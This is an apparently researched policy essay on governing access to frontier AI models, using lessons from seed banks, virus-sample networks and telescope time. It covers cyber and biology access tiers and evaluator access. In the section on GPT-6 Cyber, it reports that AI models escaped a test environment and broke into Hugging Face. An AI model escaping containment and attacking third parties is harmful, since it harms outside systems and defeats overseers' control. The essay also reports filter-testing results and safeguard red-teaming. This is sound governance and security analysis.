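# Sharing frontier AI capability safely: lessons from seed banks, pathogen-sample sharing and research telescopes

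## What is being shared, and what a governed commons is

A governed commons is a resource that many parties use under rules about who may use it, how, and with what duties. Village pastures and irrigation canals are old examples. Seed banks, international networks for exchanging virus samples and large research telescopes are newer ones, and some of them have run for decades. Each has a steward, the body that holds the resource and applies the access rules. Similarly, the companies that build the most capable AI models must choose whether to publish a model, keep it to themselves, or let some people use it on conditions. Stewards of existing commons have tried many kinds of conditions, and their record is evidence about which ones might work for AI.

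### Rivalry and exclusion

Economists classify goods by rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with fish in a lake or an hour on a telescope. Knowledge is the standard example of a non-rival good, since reading a theorem leaves no less of it for the next reader. Excludability is how easily someone can prevent others from using the good.

Hess and Ostrom (2007) sort goods into four kinds by whether one person's use leaves less for others and how easily people can be kept out. Doughnuts are private goods because each one can be eaten only once and is easy to withhold. A journal subscription is a club good because the publisher can shut out anyone who has not paid, but one subscriber's reading leaves no less for the others. Sunsets are public goods because nobody can use them up or fence them off. Fisheries and irrigation systems are common-pool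 resources, which cause the most trouble because users can exhaust the supply and are hard to keep out.

Real resources fall somewhere between these poles, and their position can change, as Halewood (2013) shows in *What kind of goods are plant genetic resources for food and agriculture?* Exclusion depends largely on barriers people create, such as fences, patents or passwords. For most of history farmers passed seeds around freely, but over the past half-century biotechnology and new legal rights have turned a growing share of them into private property. Governments can also make resources more public. According to Louafi in *Global public good*, crop seeds are public goods because the members of an international treaty decided to make them so, not because of their nature.

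A steward's options depend on how hard it is to keep people out. A steward who can easily exclude people can set detailed conditions for access and change them later. Where exclusion is difficult or impossible, the steward has to rely on contracts, reputation and penalties after the fact.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's principles

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay on population growth that used a shared pasture as its example. Each herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while the damage to the grass is shared by all the herders. Suppose ten herders use a field, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 15 worth of damage to the grazing. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 1.5, and gains 8.5 overall, while the group as a whole loses 5. Every herder has the same incentive to add cows, and together they ruin the field.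 Hardin saw only two ways to prevent this, private ownership or government control.

Hardin's arithmetic holds for a pasture without rules. Hess and Ostrom (2003) argue in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* that he mistakenly wrote as if every jointly owned pasture were open to all. He also assumed that herders barely communicate and think only of their own immediate gain. Both assumptions matter to the result. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and her colleagues found that players who could not talk overused a shared fund even more than theory predicted. Overuse fell when players could talk, even though nothing enforced their agreements.

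Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, later wrote that the most serious mistake in his original essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He accepted that a managed commons may work or fail depending on the details, but still held that an unmanaged one ends in ruin once demand outgrows supply.

Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* had by then supplied the field evidence. It drew on fisheries, irrigation systems, forests and pastures whose users had made their own rules, some of them centuries earlier. The specific rules varied enormously, and no single set of them went reliably with success. At a more general level the lasting systems did have features in common, which the failed ones lacked. Hess and Ostrom list eight:

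1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
2. The rules fit local needs and conditions.
3. People who live under the rules can usually take part in changing them.
4. Outside authorities respect the community's right to make its own rules.
5. The community has a system for monitoring its members' behaviour.
6. Penalties are graduated, starting light and growing heavier.
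7. Members can settle disputes cheaply.
8. Larger systems organise all these tasks in nested layers, from the local level upward.

Hess and Ostrom call the list a place to start an investigation and note that it came from small, homogeneous systems, so it should not be read as a recipe. Five years later, in *The Unfolding of the Knowledge Commons*, Hess (2012) reported that researchers had still not tested the principles of local commons against global ones, where regions may be very unequal. Seed exchange and virus sharing are global, so the principles may not fully apply to them.

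Rules benefit everyone in the group, including members who did nothing to write them, so each member has a reason to leave the drafting to somebody else. Hess and Ostrom point out that members are also tempted to leave monitoring and punishment to others. A commons can therefore have good rules but no one paying for inspectors.

### When the resource is knowledge

Reading a book does not use up its ideas the way grazing uses up grass. When Hess and Ostrom applied the theory to knowledge, enclosure largely replaced overuse as the main threat. Enclosure happens when somebody uses patents, licences or high prices to shut others out of what they used to share. Neglect is another threat, since archives decay if nobody maintains them. Having too many owners can also do harm. The legal scholar Michael Heller used the term "anticommons" for cases in which overlapping patents leave scarce scientific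 resources underused.

*A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2005) divides a knowledge commons into ideas, artifacts and facilities to identify which parts are rival. Ideas are never rival. Artifacts, such as books, maps and files, express ideas, and they vary: a printed book serves one reader at a time, while a digital file can serve thousands. Facilities are the libraries, archives and networks that store and deliver the artifacts, and they cost money to run. For example, CGIAR, a partnership of international agricultural research centres, can supply a single seed sample cheaply, but Halewood put the upkeep of its collections at about $20 million a year. Without that money, the stock would eventually shrink until one person's request could deprive another.

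Hess and Ostrom argue that the more people who share useful knowledge, the greater the common good. That argument is weaker when the knowledge can also help someone do serious harm, as with pathogens and AI models.

### Seeds, viruses and telescopes

Seed banks keep samples of crop varieties and send them to breeders and researchers. CGIAR's banks supply anyone in the world who asks. In 2001 governments adopted a treaty, in force since 2004, that pools many of the crops most important for food security. Each sample from the pool comes with a standard contract. Members worry about misuse through private appropriation, in which a company takes material from the pool and then uses patents or other legal rights to block others' access to it.

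Pathogen-sharing systems move virus samples and their genetic sequences between laboratories. The longest-running example is influenza. The virus keeps changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. Since 1952, the World Health Organization, the United Nations' health agency, has coordinated a network of laboratories that collects and studies them. Countries that send viruses have bargained for a share of the resulting vaccines. A virus can kill people if it escapes from a laboratory by accident or if someone releases it on purpose.

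Almost no university can afford a large telescope, so governments and research bodies build them jointly or open them to outside astronomers. Astronomers request far more observing time than ground and space telescopes can provide, so a panel of scientists called a time allocation committee ranks the proposals. Misuse mostly means unfair allocation, where reviewers may favour colleagues or take ideas from confidential proposals. A rarer worry is that telescopes will expose secrets, because a camera that surveys the whole sky also photographs military satellites whose orbits some governments want to hide.

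Some of these harms can be repaired and others cannot. A court can strike down a wrongful patent, and an astronomer who is unfairly denied telescope time can apply again the next year, but nobody can undo an epidemic. Ostrom's principle that penalties should start light suits a herder who grazes too many cattle. It is a poor fit for a laboratory whose first offence may cause a catastrophe, so rules on pathogens put more weight on checks before access.

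### What there is to share in an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

An interface is a channel, such as a chat page or a connection for other software, through which users send requests to a model and receive answers while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Structured access means letting people use a model only through such a controlled interface. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that these technical arrangements are instruments of governance, on a par with written rules. A developer who withholds weights has set a rule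 about access, even if no document records it.

The hard cases involve dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the owner fix them or an intruder break in, and the two often make requests that look the same.

Proposals to "share AI" can mean sharing the weights, sharing the use of the model, or sharing the benefits of that use.

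Sharing a model's weights gives users the most freedom, but it cannot be undone. It also reaches fewer people than the word "open" suggests. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that weights do nothing on their own, because running a large model takes expensive computers and skilled engineers. They compare this to a free library so vast that readers cannot find a book without hiring a private guide. The books are still public goods, but in practice only people who can pay for a guide can read them.

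Sharing the use of a model lets people benefit from it without owning the computers needed to run it. The steward can watch for abuse and close an account. Tan and colleagues see that power as a defect, because a company can withdraw access at any time from researchers or whole countries that may have come to depend on it. For safety, the same power is the main advantage. It therefore matters a great deal who holds it and on what grounds they may use it.

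People can also receive the benefits of a model without direct access to it, much as a country can receive a vaccine without handling the virus. In seed and virus agreements, benefit-sharing means returning money, products, data or training to those who supplied the resource. The term has a looser meaning in AI policy. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines it as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. This definition does not require recipients to have supplied anything. In their summary of that work, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits.

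Sharing access to AI does not guarantee that its benefits are shared. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) noted that open release lets users profit from a model without paying its developer, but expected this effect to be limited, partly because open-source developers lack the computing power and money to compete with the large laboratories. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) holds that people in many places will benefit from advanced AI only with more investment in local infrastructure and technical support.

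Six things that stewards share, or might share, differ in the properties that decide which rules can work:

| What the steward shares | Rivalry | Ease of copying | Worst misuse | Can the steward withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Low while stocks last; high for the last few seeds of a variety | Easy: most crops produce more seed | Private appropriation | Only by refusing future requests |
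| Virus samples | Low once a laboratory can grow more; high for a scarce original specimen | Moderate: needs skill and a safe laboratory | Accidental release or deliberate attack | Only in part: recipients may keep or pass on what they have |
| Sequence data | None | Trivial | Use in recreating a dangerous virus | No, once the data are public |
| Telescope time | High | Impossible, though the resulting data are easy to copy | Unfair allocation or exposure of secrets | Yes, until the observation takes place |
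| Model weights | None for the file; high for the computers that run it | Trivial to copy, expensive to run | Removal of safeguards, then use in an attack | No, once copies are out |
| Model use | Moderate: users compete for computing capacity | Hard to copy directly; outputs can help train an imitation | Help with an attack, such as a break-in to computer systems | Yes, for future use |

Model weights are most like DNA sequence data. Halewood remarks that a sequence is easy to post online and impossible to get back, and the same is true of a file of weights. Model use is more like telescope time, because the user works on the steward's machine and the steward can prevent the next session. But the steward can't take back the answers users already have, and with enough of them a rival can attempt distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

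### Judging a rule

For any access rule, whether it governs seeds or software, we can ask how many users gained access, what kinds of users they were, and what misuse the rule prevented, detected or punished.

The first cannot be judged by totals alone. A bank that sends out thousands of samples, nearly all to well-funded institutes in rich countries, is less open than its totals suggest. The second is harder to judge, because a record with no violations may mean that the rule stopped people, that nobody tried to break it, or that nobody was looking. Hess and Ostrom distinguish rules-in-form, which exist in a contract or statute, from rules-in-use, which people know and someone enforces. A ban on patenting shared seed is a rule-in-form as soon as the agreement is signed. To call it a rule-in-use, one would want evidence that a steward checked and that a recipient changed course or was penalized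 for not doing so.

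## How access to the strongest AI models is controlled today

Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presented structured access as a middle course between publishing a model's weights and not sharing the model at all. His main example was OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Researchers could study it through OpenAI's interface, and companies could build it into their products if OpenAI approved.

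A developer who keeps a model's weights can enforce rules on its use, such as OpenAI's ban on using GPT-3 for targeted political advertising. The developer can also withdraw the model or narrow what it does if it turns out to do serious harm. Shevlane linked this ability to change course to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. Developers can also expand access over time, as OpenAI did when it later let GPT-3's users train the model further on their own data.

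Shevlane thought the arrangement was immature. He wanted outside scientists to see much more of a model's inner workings, perhaps by sending the developer code to run on the model and getting back only the results. He also noted that OpenAI alone decided which uses of GPT-3 to permit, and suggested handing those decisions to a neutral third party. By 2026 the controls on users had become far more elaborate, but the companies still made most of the decisions.

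### One request, step by step

Suppose a security researcher has found a flaw in her own software and wants a model to write an exploit, a working attack that proves the flaw is serious. On an ordinary account the model might well refuse. OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for people like her. According to OpenAI's guide for its users, as of November 2026 her request passes through these stages:

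1. She takes out a paid plan and switches on stricter login protection, which includes a physical security key. A login credential saved on her phone is not enough.
2. She verifies her identity. OpenAI turns down anyone under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region.
3. OpenAI decides on a tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models. Daybreak Red requires separate approval and extends this to others, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, needs a further approval of its own.
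4. She turns Daybreak on before sending the request. If she connects through her company's software instead, an owner of the company's account must first enable Daybreak for a particular project, and each request has to state the tier. Otherwise the standard safeguards apply.
5. OpenAI's automated controls screen the request. They can block it, slow it down or pass it to a different model. If it gets through, the model itself may still refuse.
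6. OpenAI keeps records of the exchange according to data settings that are separate from Daybreak. Customers who normally have OpenAI store nothing must set up a special form of safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.
7. If she changes her plan or removes the security key, she can lose her approval. Fixing the problem does not restore it, and she has to apply again.

OpenAI uses account and identity checks to screen people, and filters to screen their requests. It needs both because a defender's request can look exactly like an attacker's, and someone who passes an identity check may still have bad intentions. The security key is meant to stop a thief from taking over an honest user's account.

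Ostrom found that lasting commons gave their members a cheap way to settle disputes. Daybreak gives its users few ways to do this. They can report a blocked request that they believe was clearly defensive, but support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Daybreak grew out of a pilot that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Filters strict enough to stop intruders had been hindering people who were securing their own software, so OpenAI proposed to screen users as well as requests. It also wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected similarly capable models, some of them open-weight, to become widely available soon.

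OpenAI offered access in three ways. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask their OpenAI representative for access for a whole team, and researchers who needed even more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in model-usage credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

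In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security questions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers would get it first. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," but any gradual rollout requires choosing who goes first. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs and BlackRock. The first credits went to smaller security specialists such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits.

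Newer models followed every couple of months. In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and started a scheme for vetted security companies to use its models on their customers' systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The gap is modest, so much of the special version's appeal probably came from its refusing fewer requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, when defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models. The Blue and Red tiers date from the same month, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

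OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, at first to a limited number of Red customers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, described extra identity requirements and more frequent check-ins between the model and OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk. OpenAI also added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI therefore put GPT-6 Cyber through a simulation of that incident to train it to stay within the systems a customer names. Vetting customers does not prevent this kind of failure, because a model can attack a third party even when its user is honest.

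Users get access partly by giving the provider information about their work. In late October OpenAI told Blue members that it would begin using data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Members objected that OpenAI would be training products to compete with their own businesses. Matin then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training, and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. A steward has to see what users do to monitor for misuse, but if it also sells competing products, users need some assurance that it won't use what it sees to develop them.

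### The withdrawals of August 2026

Five security researchers told TechCrunch in August that they had lost access to the programme (summarised in SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*). OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked the researchers to verify their identities again. The withdrawals had looked like a deliberate tightening because OpenAI paused some of its model training over security worries in the same week.

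In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, several users reported that the verification process would not restart and that support staff could do nothing about it. One cancelled their subscription and moved to Anthropic, which had already approved them for its own programme.

OpenAI's guide to Daybreak contains an undated apology, apparently for the same episode. OpenAI said it had "corrected a technical issue" in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The error may have shut out people who had passed, or let in people who should have failed. OpenAI accepted the blame but told users to reapply under its current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

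The apology doesn't include the number of affected accounts, and five complaints are weak evidence of how often such errors happen. The case shows that a user's recourse after an error is to apply again and wait, which someone in the middle of investigating an attack might not have time to do.

### Biology

OpenAI's rules for biology put more weight on the institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply for access to the company's mainline models. The person applying must prove their identity and their authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted purposes range from vaccine development to supervised teaching.

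In the contract, OpenAI asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who might abuse their access, and a named person who watches for such threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI cannot see who is using its models inside a university or a drug company, so it relies on the organisation to do part of the monitoring.

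Most of the obligations fall on the customer. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund whenever it judges this necessary, and may change the terms by posting a new version. The customer must cover certain costs if use that breaks the terms harms a third party, unless the customer is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

Users need separate approval for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life-science research and treats as its most capable model in biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access for developers of defensive tools, such as early outbreak-detection systems, and access for selected US and allied public-health agencies. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, is an early user. The scheme is open to "qualified applicants globally", but the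 announcement does not define "qualified".

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic initially limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a much smaller group. The model was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the system. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave it through *Project Glasswing* (2026) to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

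The aim was to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits run out, partners pay by the amount of text they process. Anthropic asked partners to tell one another what they learned where they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

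Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed its policy on disclosing findings after lawmakers and others argued that the restrictions could leave smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent danger. Such a warning may be the only benefit that a small company outside the project gets from it.

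By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries barely covered by the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

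This is a sensible way to protect the most people with limited places, but it favours organisations that are already large. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that access to models had become a competitive advantage for security companies. Anthropic had not yet set up a formal programme for deciding who got access. Later in June, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the US government blocked the successor model, Mythos 5, and then restored access for a small group of defenders.

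In August Anthropic found a way to bring the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more people without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool, can have Mythos 5 examine code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it to turn a flaw into an attack. This lowers the risk but does not eliminate it, because the list could still help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code.

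### Many flaws found, few fixed

Glasswing's partners eventually reported far more flaws than the first totals suggested. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic put the number at 129,000 or more verified flaws between April and July, over 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. The figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and fewer than half of the respondents disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

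Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of its own findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked 217 as fixed, about 3% of the public ones. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a service that helps companies decide which flaws to repair first, but the counts come from Anthropic's own records. They cannot be compared directly with the partners' survey, which covers different flaws.

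Each finding creates work for the software's maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Anthropic acknowledged in June that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. In August it created a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security, part of it for patching. Giving the model to more organisations will not make software much safer if nobody has time to act on its findings.

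### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Glasswing members moved to the top tier. As Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* described the arrangement in December, all three tiers include Mythos models and differ in what Anthropic lets people do with them:

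| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

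Applicants for Red Team Access must show that they do red-team work. A security firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm with neither can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can provide a sample of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

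The higher tiers also have stricter security rules, including background checks and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic retains participants' data to look for misuse, except for organisations with an exemption. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

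Anthropic tested its filters on a set of simulated multi-stage attacks. Todd reports that the filters stopped the public version of the model at the first prompt every time, and stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50 attacks, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

The tier is meant to produce this result, since a professional tester needs a model that will attack. It also means that for this kind of attack Anthropic relies on choosing the right people and noticing afterwards if it chose wrongly. A mistaken approval does far more harm in the Red Team tier than in the Defense tier, which explains the longer reviews and the cap on users.

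### Ordinary users and independent researchers

Most people never apply for any of this and encounter the controls only when a model refuses a request. In June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models, it sent some risky questions about security and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative at launch and would also redirect some legitimate work. Public models can still review code and repair known flaws, which covers much everyday security work.

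Under Anthropic's rules, independent researchers who look for flaws can get Defense Access but cannot apply for the tier that covers writing exploits, however good their record. To apply, they would have to join an organisation. This restriction gives Anthropic a legal entity to hold responsible but excludes some capable people.

Approval helps scientists who want to study the model itself even less. It changes which security questions the model will answer, whereas Shevlane wanted researchers to see more of how the model works than commercial users can. Outside the companies, evaluators have come closest to this kind of access.

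### Evaluators

Evaluators test whether a model is dangerous, ideally before its release. They often need a version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal may hide what the model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators' access along three dimensions: how deeply they can inspect the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

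With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see the whole model, including the activity inside the network, and train it further. The company may also share information about the training data, its own test results and the details of its safeguards. The time evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days.

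Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels. Black-box access with minimal information may be enough for a minor update. For a significant jump in ability, they recommend grey-box access and substantial information. They recommend white-box access and comprehensive information for a much larger jump, or when the decision to release depends on the results. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

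Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also creates risks. A dishonest evaluator could use an unguarded model to plan a cyberattack, and even grey-box data can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire, as other industries do with auditors. In practice, evaluators have typically had only days rather than weeks, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

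The evaluation group METR (2026) had relatively good access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning (the text it generates while working on a problem). Charnock and colleagues would still class this as black-box access, because METR could not examine the model's internals. METR disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Readers can trust that METR ran real tests, but they cannot know what it might have written if it had not needed OpenAI's approval.

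Evaluators have also examined models that the public cannot use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested safeguards as well as models. Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of the filters that protect its models, and their testers found a range of weaknesses that Anthropic could then fix.

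In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The pilot that followed in November placed staff from four outside organisations inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the promise.

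Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the four assessors had narrow assignments and that only two of them seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees. Apollo Research said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff matters because it reveals problems an outsider would not think to look for.

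OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It also stressed that assessors would see some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both accounts may be accurate, because an assessor could learn a great deal about the assigned subject and still miss a problem in another team.

### What the companies publish

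Anthropic has reported that Glasswing had roughly 200 organisations by June, and has published the number of countries they came from. It has also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced security tools. Even 200,000 would be a thousand times as many as Glasswing had. The October tiers opened the programme to far more applicants, but Anthropic's guide to them doesn't include the number of approvals or refusals. OpenAI has named many of its early members, but its February and April announcements don't include totals. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often either company turns applicants down, or whether people in some countries fare worse than others.

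There is less evidence on misuse. In September, Anthropic published a report on eight months of attempts to use Claude for malicious purposes. Anthropic's *Security* page describes the report as a set of case studies of operations that its staff disrupted. Case studies show that the monitoring catches some abuse, but not how much it misses. To judge vetting, one would also need to know how many of the offenders had verified accounts. OpenAI's biology customers must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within a day, but their contract does not require OpenAI to tell anyone else.

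## One standard contract for every seed sample

The shared seed pool, which treaty members call the Multilateral System, operates under the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (the Plant Treaty). The pool covers 35 food crops and 29 forage plants grown to feed animals. Wheat, rice, maize and beans are on the list, while soybeans and olives are not. According to Plant Success' *International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture Fact Sheet* (2022), the pool contains government-controlled, public-domain samples of these crops, the collections of CGIAR and other gene banks, and whatever individuals and institutions choose to add. A company's own breeding lines stay outside unless the company contributes them.

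### Why governments fixed the terms

Seeds outside the pool generally fall under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that leaves each country in control of its genetic resources. A breeder who wants such seeds must accept the provider's terms or negotiate. The Global Plant Council's *Access to crop seeds through an SMTA* explains that negotiation takes time and legal skill, and that having to repeat it for every request could put researchers off.

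The problem grows with the number of ancestors in a new variety. A breeder who combines seeds from ten gene banks under separate deals might have to negotiate ten contracts and pay ten royalties on one variety. The Plant Treaty makes all ten contracts identical, and together they require only one payment.

This contract is the standard material transfer agreement, or SMTA. Experts began work on it in October 2004, the treaty's governing body adopted it in June 2006, and gene banks have used it since January 2007. Neither side may vary the terms, according to *The Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which hosts the treaty. FAO's *Basic Features of the SMTA* credits the fixed text with much lower transaction costs than case-by-case bargaining. The fixed text also gives a small university the same terms as a multinational seed company.

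### From gene bank to breeder

Suppose a breeder in Kenya wants a disease-resistant wheat line from CIMMYT, CGIAR's maize and wheat centre in Mexico. CIMMYT's *Frequently Asked Questions on the SMTA* (2017) includes a flow diagram of the duties she may take on under the standard contract. The full terms are in the *Standard Material Transfer Agreement*, the copy of the contract used by ECPGR, a European network of gene banks.

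CIMMYT must send the seed promptly and charge no more than the minimal cost of supplying it. It must include the information it holds about the sample but does not have to track the sample afterwards. The breeder can accept the contract by signing it, by clicking a box online, or by using seed that arrives with the terms in the packet.

She may use the seed only for research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. Lopez's *Legal provisions for distribution of seeds with a SMTA* explains that CIMMYT could not supply it under this contract if she wanted to use it to develop a drug. If she keeps a stock of the seed, she must offer it to others on the same terms. She must also share the non-confidential results of her research through the treaty's information system.

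When she passes the seed to a colleague, they enter into a new SMTA and she notifies the governing body. The colleague then has the same duties she had, and she is no longer responsible for what happens to that seed. The contract also covers unfinished varieties that she has bred from the CIMMYT line, but she can decide who gets these and add her own conditions, including a price. About 21,000 of the recorded contracts cover unfinished varieties.

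The duties therefore reach people whom CIMMYT has never dealt with, as long as everyone in the chain issues a new contract. If the breeder hands over seed without one, she is in breach, but her colleague has not agreed to anything.

Recipients may not claim patents or other rights that would limit access to the seed or its genetic parts "in the form received" from the pool. The breeder cannot patent the CIMMYT line itself, but she may be able to patent a new variety she develops from it, in which case she may owe a share of her sales. It is unclear whether the wording stops a company from patenting a gene it isolates from the seed, since the company could argue that it did not receive the gene in that form.

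CGIAR's own centres sometimes seek patents or sign exclusive licences on improved lines bred from pooled seed. They argue that companies need an incentive to develop these lines further and bring them to farmers. The centres publish details of these deals, and an independent group reviews their annual reports on them.

### Who can enforce the contract

A gene bank has little reason to pursue a recipient who fails to pay, because it gave the seed away and any money owed would go to an international fund. The treaty's members therefore made FAO a third-party beneficiary, which lets it enforce contracts it did not sign. FAO can ask both sides for information and samples, and it can start a dispute on behalf of the whole system. The parties first negotiate and may then try mediation. If that fails, any of them can take the case to binding arbitration.

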